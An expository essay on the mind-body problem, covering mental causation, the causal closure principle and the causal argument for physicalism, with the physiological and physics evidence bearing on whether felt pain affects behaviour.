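# Physical determination of behaviour and the reality of conscious experience

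## Three questions about the brain, behaviour and experience

The mind–body problem is how thoughts, feelings and perceptions fit into the world that physics, chemistry and biology describe. One part of it, the problem of mental causation, concerns what effects thoughts and feelings have. People ordinarily assume that they have many, for example that thirst makes people go to the tap and a headache makes them go to the medicine cabinet. Physiologists, however, explain the body's movements through nerves and muscles, and their explanations seem to leave no role for how thirst or a headache feels.

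René Descartes held that body and mind are different kinds of thing, that the body takes up space and the mind does not, and that each acts on the other. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask him how this could be, since a body moves when something touches and pushes it, and a soul that takes up no space cannot touch anything. Most philosophers no longer believe in souls, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003, last revised 2023), they still face the difficulty and now ask how the mental features of a brain, as opposed to its electrical and chemical ones, could make a body move.

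### A hand on a hot stove

A person touches a hot stove, pulls the hand away and says "that hurts". Three questions arise about this small episode.

1. Do physical causes settle the movement and the words?
2. How is the felt pain related to the state of the brain?
3. Does the felt pain make any difference to what happens?

There is good reason to doubt that pain caused the first jerk of the arm, although most people would say that the hand came away because it hurt. Nerve endings in the skin send signals to the spinal cord, where the path divides. *The causal efficacy of consciousness* describes how, when a foot is burnt, some signals pass to the motor neurons that pull the limb back, while others travel up to the brain. The spinal branch can work without the brain. In *Fast-conducting mechanonociceptors uniquely engage reflexive and affective pain circuitry*, researchers cut the spinal cords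 of mice in the middle of the back and then used light to activate pain fibres in the hind paws. The mice still jerked their paws away. *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups* explains that land mammals with a severed cord show no conscious response to a pinched foot because the signal never reaches the brain.

In people with intact spinal cords, the timing is suggestive but less decisive. Eckert and Riley (2013), in *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change*, gave ten volunteers painful shocks to the index finger as a laboratory substitute for the stove. In the two muscles for which they give average times, the response began 78 to 94 milliseconds after the shock. Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, shocked the sole of the foot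 and found an average of 91 milliseconds for the reflex, against about 259 for pressing a button on feeling pain. The button press does not show exactly when the pain began, because pressing takes time too, and the current was weaker. The slow, burning ache that follows a burn is a clearer case. Its nerve fibres conduct at roughly one metre per second, according to *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*, so the signal takes most of a second just to travel up the arm, and the hand has already pulled away by then.

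The words "that hurts" are a better test than the jerk of the arm of whether the feeling of pain affects what a person does. Saying them requires the brain, not just a spinal reflex. They normally come after the pain has begun, and they are about the pain, so if the feeling makes a difference anywhere in the episode, it should make a difference to these words.

### Experience, events and properties

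The felt pain is a conscious experience, meaning a state there is something it is like to be in. Philosophers also call this "phenomenal consciousness". *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (Mørch, 2023) uses the example of seeing red. The definition concerns how a state feels to whoever is in it, not what the state detects or what behaviour follows. If a mouse's spinal cord is severed, the part below the cut can still detect an injury and move a paw in response, but that doesn't settle whether anything feels the injury.

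Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is physical or is nothing over and above the physical. The second half of the definition covers things like the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001). The court does not seem to be identical with any physical object, such as its building or its judges. A physicalist can still accept that the court exists, provided that its existence involves nothing beyond the physical facts. One of the main disputes is about what this condition means in the case of pain.

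An event is a particular happening at a particular time and place, such as someone touching a stove this morning. A property is a feature that many things can share. *Mental Causation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a pumpkin and a squash that are both orange. An event has many properties, and not all of them need matter to its effects. If a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word on a high note, her singing causes the shattering through its acoustic properties, and the word's meaning contributes nothing.

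The same could be true of pain. Suppose that the pain is an event in the brain and that this event causes her words. It might do so entirely through its electrical and chemical properties, so that its hurting makes no more difference than the meaning of the soprano's word. "The pain made her say it" would then be true in one sense and badly misleading in another. Whether felt pain makes a difference therefore depends on whether the hurting does, and identifying an event as the cause does not settle that.

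### Why one answer does not supply the others

Suppose physiologists traced every step from the scorched skin to the movement of the tongue and found a sufficient physical cause for each. This would show that physical causes determine the behaviour, but not what the pain is. Someone could accept all these findings and think either that the pain is one of the brain states along the way or that the brain produces it as a by-product.

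Philosophers illustrate this point with the zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. If physical causes settle behaviour, a zombie that touches a hot stove pulls its hand back at the same millisecond as the person would and says "that hurts" in the same tone of voice. Philosophers disagree about whether such a creature is possible and what would follow for physicalism if it were, but the example is a reminder that someone could list every physical cause and effect without mentioning feeling.

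The trace of nerve signals also would not prove that the pain does nothing. An effect can have two causes, each sufficient without the other, as when two stones hit a window at the same instant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, some might also have a non-physical cause. To conclude that a non-physical pain has no effect, one must also assume that there are not two such causes every time somebody speaks or moves. That assumption is plausible, but the trace does not establish it.

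Starting from the nature of pain also leaves questions open. If pain is non-physical, it may or may not affect neurons. If the painful event is physical, the soprano's problem remains until someone specifies whether the hurting is itself a physical property. Most people feel certain that pain makes a difference, but they can be certain of this without knowing whether it does so because pain is a brain state or because something outside physics acts on the brain.

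Finding the brain state that goes with pain would not close these gaps either. Philosophers usually call that state "C-fibre stimulation", which is a placeholder, since real C-fibres are the slow nerves that run from the skin. Everyone can accept that pain and the brain state occur together. Gottfried Leibniz thought that God had set mind and body to run in step, like two synchronised clocks, without either affecting the other. A perfect correlation is as consistent with his view as with any other.

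### Five positions

Interactionists hold that pain is non-physical, that the brain produces it, and that it acts back on the brain and helps cause what the burnt person says. Most of them therefore deny that physical causes determine everything the person does.

Epiphenomenalists agree that the brain produces a non-physical pain but deny that the pain has any effect on the body. They hold that physical causes alone move the hand and the tongue, and that the same causes would have produced the same words without the pain.

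According to the identity theory, each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of physical state, so pain is a brain state. The pain causes what a person says about it because the brain state does, and no second cause is needed.

Non-reductive physicalists say that the brain state realises the pain, meaning that it plays the role that makes a state a pain. Injury sets it off, and it leads to winces and complaints. In an octopus, a quite different physical state might play the same role. Non-reductive physicalists want to say both that physical causes determine the behaviour and that pain makes a difference to it. Their critics reply that the brain state already causes all of the behaviour, leaving nothing for the pain to cause.

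Illusionists hold that experience seems to have special phenomenal properties but does not have them. On this view, when someone burns a hand, a brain state moves the hand, produces the words they say about the burn, and produces their conviction that it has an indescribable raw feel. The raw feel does not exist, so it cannot cause anything.

| Position | Do physical causes settle the movement and the words? | What is the felt pain? | Does it make a difference? |
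|---|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Usually no | Something non-physical that the brain produces | Yes |
| Epiphenomenalism | Yes | Something non-physical that the brain produces | No |
| Identity theory | Yes | A state of the brain | Yes, because the brain state does |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Yes | A state that the brain state realises | Yes, though critics doubt that the view allows it |
| Illusionism | Yes | A brain state that seems to have a raw feel and lacks one | The brain state does; the raw feel does not exist |

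### Physical causes without determinism

Someone can answer "yes" in the table's column on physical causes without accepting determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. The terminology is confusing because the philosopher Stephen Yablo uses the name "Physical Determinism" for the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. But according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, Yablo and others also point out that a physical cause may count as sufficient if it fixes the effect's objective probability.

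Suppose that the state of a person's brain just after they burn themselves on a stove gives a 90 per cent chance that they will say "that hurts" and a 10 per cent chance that they will swear, and that nothing determines in advance which they will do. Determinism is then false of this person's speech, but a non-physical pain would still make no difference of its own. To do so, it would have to change the odds, which physical causes have already fixed. If the person swears, that happens by chance and not because a non-physical pain caused it.

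Some writers look for the mind's influence in chance physical events. The physicist Henry Stapp has argued that contemporary physics leaves causal gaps and that the mind fills them. His argument implies that physical causes are incomplete, which is a much stronger claim than that some events happen by chance.

Determinism can also be true when physical causes are not sufficient. If souls obeyed exact laws of their own and affected neurons accordingly, every word a person spoke would follow from earlier conditions, but a physiologist who studied only the brain would find movements without a sufficient physical cause. Saying that physical causes settle an action means that they fix either the action or its probability. So the puzzle about experience does not depend on how quantum mechanics is interpreted, and it is separate from the question of whether anyone could have acted otherwise.

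### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, has polled professional philosophers on these questions, most recently, by its own listing, in October and November 2020. It invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries and the rest publishing in English, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. On the mind, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned toward physicalism, 32.1 per cent accepted or leaned toward non-physicalism, and 15.9 per cent gave another answer. Adjusting for respondents' gender and specialisms lowers the physicalist share by about two percentage points, so it is safer to say that about half favour physicalism than that a majority do.

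A separate question asked about consciousness in particular, and respondents could endorse more than one view.

| View of consciousness | Accept or lean toward, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Functionalism (a state is conscious because of the causal role it plays) | 33.0% |
| Dualism (consciousness is not physical) | 22.0% |
| Identity theory | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism (experience is a basic and widespread feature of matter) | 7.5% |
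| Eliminativism (consciousness does not exist) | 4.5% |
| Other | 22.7% |

Present-day non-reductive physicalism grew out of functionalism, and eliminativism is the closest option on the list to illusionism. These figures are a little less reliable than those on physicalism, because PhilPapers required only a sixth of the respondents to answer the question on consciousness. The others who answered it had chosen to continue the survey. In the compulsory group, support was slightly lower for dualism and slightly higher for functionalism.

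Some physicalists think consciousness is hard to explain. Of the respondents, 62.4 per cent said there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. That is almost twice the share who reject physicalism. When asked about zombies, 24.4 per cent said they are possible, 36.5 per cent said they are conceivable but not possible, and 16.4 per cent said they are inconceivable.

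These are all opinions about what experience is. None of the survey's hundred questions was about whether experience affects behaviour, and the 22 per cent who favour dualism may include both interactionists, who think it does, and epiphenomenalists, who think it doesn't.

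## The causal closure principle and the argument for physicalism

Epiphenomenalists and most physicalists agree that physical causes determine what a burnt person does and says. This applies a general principle called causal closure. A subject is causally closed if the causes of what happens in it always lie within it, and most subjects are not closed. David Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, points out that biology is not closed, because a meteorite brought on the extinction of the dinosaurs, and that the mind is not closed either, because sitting on a drawing pin causes pain. Physics, however, seems to be closed. A muscle contracts because of electrochemical activity in the nerves, which is caused by earlier activity in the motor cortex, and so on back through entirely physical causes.

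Papineau's exact formulation is that if a physical effect has a sufficient immediate cause at all, it has a sufficient immediate physical cause. Each qualification excludes a particular kind of case.

A "sufficient" physical cause is one that produces its effect without non-physical help. Suppose that nerve signals bring the tongue muscles halfway to moving and a non-physical pain supplies the rest. The words "that hurts" would then have a physical cause, but not a sufficient one, because the muscles would not have moved without the pain.

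The word "immediate" rules out physical causes that produce their effects only by way of something non-physical. For example, a brain event might cause a non-physical pain, which then causes the words. The brain event would be a sufficient cause of the words, but not an immediate one.

The clause "insofar as it has a sufficient cause at all" allows for chance. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. Without the clause, a single decaying atom would refute the principle. However, Montero points out in *Varieties of Causal Closure* that if quantum events have no sufficient causes, closure is true of them only in an empty sense, and they may make up a large part of the world or even all of it.

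The usual repair adds that physical causes fix the probabilities of such events. Papineau argues that this rules out non-physical influences, since they would have to change probabilities that physical causes have already fixed. Montero accepts the repair for the sake of argument but notes that it would not cover events so random that nothing fixes even their probabilities.

### The argument, premise by premise

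Closure does not imply physicalism without help. The causal argument for physicalism adds two premises to it:

1. Conscious experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect that has a sufficient immediate cause has one that is physical.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not routinely have two separate causes, each sufficient without the other.
4. Therefore, those experiences are physical.

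Suppose that someone's pain causes them to say "that hurts" a moment later. The second premise implies that some physical event, presumably in the brain, is also enough to cause the words. The third implies that the pain and the brain event are not two separate causes, so the pain is not separate from the brain event. The reasoning is not specific to pain, and Papineau also applies it to hurricanes. A hurricane destroys houses, but the destruction already has physical causes, so the hurricane is not separate from those causes.

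The argument has to concern the hurting itself, not just the event that hurts, or it won't solve the problem of the soprano and the glass. Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, addresses this by treating an event as an object's having a property at a time. On that definition, the pain and the brain event are identical only if being in pain is the same property as being in that brain state. A looser definition would allow the weaker conclusion that every painful event has some true physical description, which a property dualist could accept.

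The premises do not quite establish physicalism about the whole mind. As Montero observes, the argument covers only experiences that have physical effects, and a faint ache that nobody ever reacts to might have none. Montero thinks this gap is fairly harmless, because it would be odd if the aches that make people complain were physical and the others were not.

### How strong the principle has to be

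Epiphenomenalists reject the first premise and most interactionists reject the second. But some interactionists reply that they can accept closure, depending on how physicalists word it. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, collected five versions from the literature and complained that they were not all equivalent. He proposed that the principle must be strong enough for the conclusion to follow, but not so strong that it makes the third premise redundant or that no evidence could plausibly support it.

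The claim that no physical effect has a non-physical cause is too strong. Combined with the first premise, it immediately entails physicalism. Interactionists think that non-physical pains cause tongue movements, so they will see the claim as simply denying their view.

"Every physical event which has a cause has a sufficient physical cause" is too weak. Lowe's counterexample is a causal chain:

brain event (100 milliseconds before the tongue moves) → non-physical pain (90 milliseconds before) → movement of the tongue

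Here the brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, as the wording requires, in the way that pushing the first domino in a row is enough to bring down the last. The movement does not have two separate sufficient causes, because without the pain the tongue would have stayed still. All three premises are true in this case, yet the pain is non-physical, so the argument is invalid with this wording.

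A physicalist can try adding times to the closure principle, so that whenever a physical event has a cause at some moment, it has a sufficient physical cause at that moment. Jaegwon Kim, one of the best-known defenders of the causal argument, has used a version close to this. It rules out the chain as drawn, because the pain is a cause of the movement 90 milliseconds later and the chain includes no sufficient physical cause at the moment of the pain. Lowe replied that a brain event might cause a pain instantaneously, in which case the same moment would contain both a sufficient physical cause and an indispensable non-physical one.

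He also thought the wording required too much of the evidence. Time is infinitely divisible, so a scientist who had found a sufficient cause 100 milliseconds before a movement would have to assume another at every instant in between. This second objection seems less serious, since physiologists can follow a nerve impulse along its route and do not find it vanishing and reappearing, although it is harder to show that the physical activity is sufficient at each point.

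Papineau's word "immediate" rules out both forms of the chain. The brain event moves the tongue only through the pain, so it is not an immediate cause, whether or not it is simultaneous with the pain. Montero gets the same result by requiring that the sufficient cause be "physical through and through". Garcia (2014), in *Closing in on Causal Closure*, holds that the argument also needs the cause to produce its effect entirely through its physical properties. Otherwise a single brain event might have an electrical property and a felt quality that move the tongue only in combination. That event would be a sufficient physical cause, but its physical properties alone would not be sufficient.

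Lowe wanted the intermediary to explain why the many chains of neural events behind a deliberate movement, which look independent of one another, converge on one sensible action. He thought physiology left this unexplained. He compared it with a man who walks to a well and dies when the wind blows a slate off a roof onto his head. The death is a coincidence, because what brought him there had nothing to do with what loosened the slate. If a jealous neighbour had rigged a tripwire, it would not be a coincidence. Lowe suggested that a mental event might link neural chains as the tripwire links the man's walk to the falling slate. In his example, there is a sufficient physical cause before the mental event and another after it, but none at the moment the mental event acts. A scientist who found the earlier and later causes might think the physical explanation complete.

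Lowe went further and argued that interactionism can survive a principle on which the immediate causes of every physical event are all physical, as are their immediate causes, and so on back. A mental event would make it the case that certain brain events cause a certain movement, without itself being a link in the causal chain. Similarly, God might choose which possible world to make actual, with all its causes and effects. Lowe did not say how a human decision could do this, and he thought it might be unreasonable to ask for a mechanism. His proposal also requires that some physical causes do not operate by general laws. If earlier physical events and the laws of physics together fix an effect or its probability, as Papineau's versions of closure imply, it is hard to see what is left for the mental event to bring about.

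The table shows what each wording allows. The third column covers a non-physical pain that acts as a second cause alongside a sufficient physical cause.

| Wording of closure | Does it allow Lowe's chain? | Does it allow a second, non-physical cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Every caused physical event has a sufficient physical cause | Yes | Yes |
| It has one at every moment at which it has any cause | Only if the pain and the brain event are simultaneous | Yes |
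| It has an immediate one, if it has a sufficient immediate cause at all (Papineau) | No | Yes |
| Physical effects have only physical causes (Montero's "strong" closure) | No | No |
| The physical and the non-physical never interact (Montero's "two-way" closure) | No | No |

Papineau's wording comes closest to passing Lowe's test. It blocks the chain, but a dualist can still say that the tongue's movement has two sufficient causes, so the argument still needs the third premise.

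### What counts as physical

The philosopher Carl Hempel noticed a problem with the word "physical", now called Hempel's dilemma. If the word means whatever present-day physics recognises, closure is probably false, because physicists have repeatedly discovered new fundamental things and will probably discover more. A particle they found next week would count as non-physical. If "physical" means whatever a finished physics would recognise, nobody knows what closure means, since nobody knows what a finished physics would include.

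The final theory of physics might even include minds. Montero mentions the physicist Eugene Wigner's hypothesis that acts of consciousness make quantum systems settle into definite states. If that became part of the final theory, consciousness would be physical by definition while remaining a basic part of the world, which is roughly what dualists believe. Physicalists want their view to conflict with dualism, so they need a different definition of "physical".

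Papineau offers three.

- "Physical" could mean neither fundamentally mental nor fundamentally biological. Closure then implies that whatever moves the tongue is something that scientists can identify without using mental or biological categories.
- It could mean being of the same general kind as the things in current physics, which are found throughout space and time and obey simple mathematical laws. New particles would qualify, and souls presumably would not.
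- It could mean microscopic, so that every microscopic effect has a microscopic cause or a combination of them.

The first definition is the least demanding and works best in a debate about the mind. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, add that "non-mental" has to mean "not fundamentally mental". If it meant "not mental in any sense", the argument would imply that pains are not mental, which is absurd. On this definition, scientists only have to find out whether anything fundamentally mental moves matter, without having to say what "physical" means.

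Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer objected that the dilemma returns when physicalists defend closure by citing physiology, because present-day physiology does not account for every bodily movement and a future physiology might include minds. Montero and Papineau replied that the defence needs only the observation that researchers have looked hard for fundamentally mental causes and found none, so physiology does not have to be complete, now or in the future. This answers Hempel, but the defence then depends heavily on how well researchers have looked.

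*Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics* defends the use of today's theories to define the physical. It argues that these theories are certainly incomplete, but that physicists know fairly well where they are reliable, and that mental processes fall safely within that domain. If so, a revolution in black hole physics would not change the account of what happens in a neuron.

Papineau's third definition ties closure to the smallest parts of things, which makes it more controversial. In *Hylomorphism and the Causal Closure of the Physical*, Pinheiro da Silva (2026) argues that physics provides counterexamples. In the fractional quantum Hall effect, electrons confined to a very cold surface in a strong magnetic field form an unusual kind of liquid. For one such liquid, the theory predicts a single lowest-energy state on a sphere and three on a surface shaped like a ring doughnut, although the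 electrical force between any two neighbouring electrons is the same on both. He concludes that the forces between particles do not determine everything and proposes a more modest closure principle, which rules out only additional non-physical forces. Defenders of the stricter principle can reply that the shape of a surface depends on where its particles are. Either way, the shape of a surface is physical, so the example does not support the view that pain is non-physical.

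### From Lewis to Kim

Arguments from causal closure to physicalism began to appear in the 1950s. According to Papineau's *Naturalism* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Feigl, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam appealed openly to closure in 1958, and others relied on it without stating it. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1959 that experiences must be brain states, since otherwise they would explain nothing about behaviour. Papineau points out that this conclusion would not follow if non-physical experiences caused some nerve cells to fire.

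Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, gave a version with only two premises. The first is that a state is an experience of a certain sort because of its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. The second is that physics can in principle explain every physical phenomenon that has an explanation. Lewis compared experiences to the unlocked state of a bicycle lock, which is whatever state results from setting the combination and lets the lock open at a gentle pull. Someone who takes a particular lock apart may find that this state is the alignment of some slotted discs, with no further state of "unlockedness" accompanying it. Pain, likewise, is whatever state injuries typically cause and which typically causes people to wince and complain. If the second premise is true, that state is physical, and the only plausible candidates are in the brain.

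Lewis did not need a separate premise about double causes, because he argued that perfect correlation does not make something a cause. He imagined an opponent who says that a non-physical pain always accompanies the brain state by a law of nature, and so is as much a cause of the wince as the brain state is. Lewis replied that the "power on" light on a machine may come on whenever current flows, but the current drives the motor.

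The first premise is the weak point in Lewis's argument. It makes epiphenomenalism self-contradictory, because a state with no effects on behaviour could not be pain, even if it hurt. Anyone who thinks a state is pain because of how it feels will reject the premise.

The first premise of Papineau's argument is only that mental events have physical effects, which someone can accept whatever they think the word "pain" means. Because the argument does not depend on a definition of pain, it requires the third premise, which Lewis could do without. Ney treats a paper Papineau published in 2001 as the standard statement of the argument.

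Kim's version has a more cautious conclusion. As Ney reconstructs it, Kim began from the premise that mental events either cause physical events or have no physical effects, and he concluded that they are either physical or without physical effects. He placed the felt qualities of experience in the second group, because he thought that they cannot be reduced to anything physical and that, given closure, they therefore cannot affect the body. So Kim, one of the leading defenders of the causal argument, did not think that it established physicalism about how pain feels.

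### One effect with two sufficient causes

Some effects are "overdetermined", meaning that they have two separate sufficient causes. Papineau imagines a man hit simultaneously by a bullet and a bolt of lightning, either of which would have killed him. A dualist could say that speech is overdetermined too, because the brain event and the pain would each have produced the words without the other.

Bullets and lightning bolts, however, coincide rarely and only by accident. If closure is true and non-physical pains move bodies, a physical cause and a mental cause coincide every time a pain makes someone speak, wince or call a dentist. If two separate things always occur together, something presumably keeps them together. Papineau argues that a mechanism would have to ensure that a sufficient physical cause was present whenever a mental cause acted, and that no plausible mechanism comes to mind.

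A dualist might answer that the brain event causes the pain. Lowe discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke that shows how this could work. One person presses a button that lights a bonfire electrically, and the press is also a signal for a second person to hold a burning match to the wood. The two causes reliably coincide because the button press triggers both, although the fire is still overdetermined.

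This reply explains why the two causes occur together but not why their effects agree so exactly. The burning match can light wood with its own heat, whatever happens to the electrical circuit. A non-physical pain would similarly need its own power to move the tongue, and that power would always have to produce the same movement as the brain event. It would also be very hard to find evidence for this power, because the movement would have happened anyway. Lowe, who was defending interactionism, thought most interactionists would avoid the reply because it looks ad hoc.

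Ney defends the third premise differently. Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a window, and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken it, but a complete explanation of the broken window must include both throws, because mentioning only Billy's leaves out part of what happened. In the same way, if a non-physical pain overdetermined someone's words even once, the complete explanation of those words would have to mention something non-physical. Ney takes closure to mean that every caused physical event has a complete physical explanation, so no non-physical event ever overdetermines a physical one, regardless of how frequent or surprising the coincidence would be.

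This protects the third premise by strengthening the second. Papineau's closure requires only that a sufficient physical cause exist, which allows for another cause as well. Ney's requires that a full account include nothing else, which is nearly the principle that Lowe dismissed as begging the question. Evidence that brain events are sufficient for speech would not establish Ney's version, since Billy's rock was also sufficient but was not the only cause. Physicalists would also need evidence that speech has no other cause. Ney concedes that the step from closure to the ban on overdetermination needs more work and recommends that critics concentrate on it.

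Ney's paper was a response to Justin Tiehen, who had argued that the argument from closure to physicalism may be circular. If every event is physical, as physicalists believe, closure follows trivially. If that is also why closure holds, closure cannot independently support physicalism. Ney answers that one claim can entail another without explaining it, and that physicalists can trace closure to the structure of physical laws. That seems right, provided scientists can gather evidence for closure without first deciding what experience is.

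### Non-physical things without physical effects

Closure limits what can cause physical events, but it does not imply that everything is physical. Mathematical and moral facts, which are Papineau's examples, arguably have no physical effects, and closure gives no reason to think that they are physical. The same is true of Montero's invisible fairies, provided that they have no effects.

Leibniz accepted laws of motion that implied that physical causes determine every physical event. He was also certain that mind and brain are separate. He inferred that the mind does not affect the body and only corresponds to it, a doctrine known as pre-established harmony. On this view, when someone burns a hand, the burn does not cause the pain and the pain does not cause the cry.

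Epiphenomenalists share only half of this view, because they think the brain does produce pain. Most wordings of closure are compatible with both positions, since they restrict the causes of physical events and not their effects. Kim once wrote that no causal chain crosses between the physical and the non-physical, which would rule out epiphenomenalism but not Leibniz's position. Montero considers this two-way principle much harder to support than the other wordings. Physicists could have a complete account of the causes of every physical event and still not know whether some of those events also had non-physical effects.

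So closure does not refute someone willing to give up the first premise. Lewis accepted that such by-products might exist and denied only that they could be experiences. For everyone else, the case for physicalism about pain depends partly on how confident they are that pain causes behaviour.

### Identity or something weaker

The third premise excludes two separate causes, and the most obvious way for a pain and a brain event not to be separate is for them to be identical. Papineau thinks a looser connection, realisation, would also be enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person and some other form of life both think about the square root of two but share no significant physical property. The property of having that thought would then not be identical with any one brain property, although some physical property would realise it in each thinker.

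In that case the thought and its physical realiser both cause what the thinker writes down, so there is a kind of double causation after all. But Papineau argues that it differs from the case of the bullet and the lightning because the mental property supervenes on the physical one, which means that any two beings alike in the physical respect must be alike in the mental respect. The physical cause therefore guarantees the mental one, and no further mechanism is needed to explain why they always occur together. He calls this "weak" overdetermination, as opposed to the "strong" kind, which involves two independent causes.

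A dualist can agree that, given the laws of nature, pain always accompanies a certain brain state. The "must" in weak overdetermination is stronger, and means that not even God could have made the brain state without the pain. So if the causal argument is sound, any exact physical duplicate of a person in pain must also be in pain, and at least some zombies are impossible.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a stable position between identity and dualism. He (2026), in *No Stable Middle Ground*, argues that weak overdetermination cannot satisfy closure, supervenience and a ban on redundant causes together. *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Problem of Strong Closure* raises the related worry that the better arguments for closure, where they succeed, establish a stronger principle that troubles non-reductive physicalism as well as dualism. Non-reductive physicalists can reply that a cause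 is redundant only if it is a genuine addition to the others, and that a pain is not a genuine addition if the brain state makes it unavoidable. Kim's exclusion argument is meant to show that this reply fails.

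## The evidence from physics and physiology

The case for causal closure rests on scientific evidence, because a world where souls act on neurons involves no logical contradiction. Some of the greatest physicists thought they lived in such a world. The case has grown stronger and weaker as physics has changed.

### From Descartes to the living cell

Papineau's *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* traces the history through changes in which quantities physicists thought were conserved, meaning that their totals never change. Descartes thought that "quantity of motion" was conserved, which is a body's size multiplied by its speed, regardless of direction. A one-kilogram ball rolling east at two metres per second has a quantity of motion of two, and it still has two if it turns north without slowing down. A mind could therefore steer particles in the brain without breaking Descartes's law,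 as long as it did not change their speed.

Leibniz believed that Descartes had relied on this loophole. According to *Conservation of Energy* (Pitts, 2020), Descartes apparently never made this argument, and he may not have thought that the law applied to bodies with minds. Some of his followers did use the argument.

Leibniz's physics closed the loophole. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, which includes direction, so a ball that turns from east to north loses its eastward momentum and something else must gain it. Leibniz also held that the total of "living force", a forerunner of energy equal to mass multiplied by the square of speed, never changes. He thought that bodies change each other's motion only by colliding, and these two conservation laws determine the result of a collision. If two balls meet head-on, for example, they can rebound with only one pair of velocities. Papineau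 concludes that closure follows from Leibniz's physics.

That conclusion does not follow from Newton's physics, which replaced the earlier theory. Newton allowed forces that act without contact, such as gravity, and set no limit on how many kinds there might be. He and his followers came to recognise magnetic and chemical forces, and also special forces in living bodies and minds. In a cancelled passage from a draft of his *Opticks*, Newton listed the power of life and will among the principles that replenish motion in the world. A mental force would violate the conservation of momentum, since a body presumably does not push back on a mind, but Pitts finds no sign that this worried Newton. It also did not deter Leonhard Euler, the leading physicist of the mid-eighteenth century, from being a firm interactionist. Both men also thought that some collisions destroy living force, so they had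 no general law of energy conservation for a mental force to violate.

Physicists developed the law of conservation of energy in the nineteenth century. James Joule stirred water with a paddle wheel and measured how much heat a given amount of work produced. His results suggested that the motion lost to friction continues as the motion of tiny particles. Physicists also began to count potential energy, which a stone gains as it rises and slows, and which turns back into motion as it falls. By the middle of the century, they had concluded that every force conserves the sum of kinetic and potential energy.

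Hermann von Helmholtz, one of the founders of the law of conservation of energy, used it to argue against the idea of a "life force". *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, by Justin Tiehen, describes his argument. If a life force could suspend a body's weight, someone could lift the body without doing work, restore its weight and make it do work as it fell. Repeating this would give a perpetual motion machine, which the law rules out.

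Helmholtz's argument excludes forces that switch on and off without using energy, but not a mental force that stores whatever energy it takes and returns it by a fixed law. Papineau thinks such a force would have been consistent with the new physics. James Clerk Maxwell and others raised the possibility that a mind might direct a body through a violation of energy conservation too small to notice, much as a finger on a trigger supplies almost none of the energy that drives the bullet.

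According to Papineau, the most important evidence against mental forces came from physiology. From the late nineteenth century, researchers learned a great deal about how nerves, muscles and brains work, and in the twentieth century about the chemistry inside cells. They found nothing that seemed to require forces beyond the basic physical ones.

Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, distinguishes two arguments in Papineau's fuller account of this history. The first is that apparently special forces have repeatedly turned out to be combinations of a few basic ones, so a mental force probably would too. This gives only modest support, because most of the successes were in subjects such as chemistry, where few people expected minds to intervene. The second is that detailed investigation of the body would have revealed any special forces by now, and it has not. The strength of this argument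 depends on where physiologists have looked. Pitts (2019) points out in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* that Descartes thought the body was a machine and would have expected ordinary physics to hold in the stomach and the elbow. Evidence against him therefore has to come from the brain. Some of it does, since neurons are cells too, but the physiological evidence as a whole is less decisive than its volume suggests.

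### The Core Theory

Besides searching the body for unknown forces, physicists can ask whether the particles that make it up could respond to any. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, Sean Carroll (2021) argues that these particles could not respond enough to affect how a brain works.

His argument concerns the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak, which in practice means anywhere not close to a black hole. The Core Theory is a quantum field theory, in which particles are disturbances in fields that extend through space. Physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity, but *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022) explains that at ordinary energies gravity can be treated much like the other forces, with very small quantum corrections.

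The Core Theory leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, and something deeper may underlie it. Carroll claims that it is still accurate as long as interacting particles exchange less than a certain amount of energy. Physicists call such a theory "effective". Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electron volts, where one electron volt is the energy that an electron gains in crossing one volt. The electrochemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electron volts. For a brain to lie outside the theory's range, physicists would have to be wrong about that range by a factor of about a billion.

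Pain might still act on the brain through a field that nobody has discovered. To change what a neuron does, the field would have to push the electrons or other particles in the neuron. In quantum field theory, the interaction that lets a field push electrons also lets colliding electrons and their antiparticles produce particles of that field, and its strength governs both processes. Experiments should therefore have detected any field that interacts strongly enough to affect a neuron. Some fields may well interact too weakly to have been detected, but they would also interact too weakly to change what a person says. The field's particles might instead be too heavy for any collider to produce, but then the field's effects at the low energies found in a brain would be minute.

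Carroll argues similarly against the suggestion that electrons have varying mental states. An electron has two spin states, and physicists must count both when they calculate how often electrons scatter off one another. If electrons could also be "happy" or "sad", the extra states would change the scattering rates, and the measured rates exclude this. If every electron were happy all the time, the rates would stay the same, but the happiness would not affect anything an electron does.

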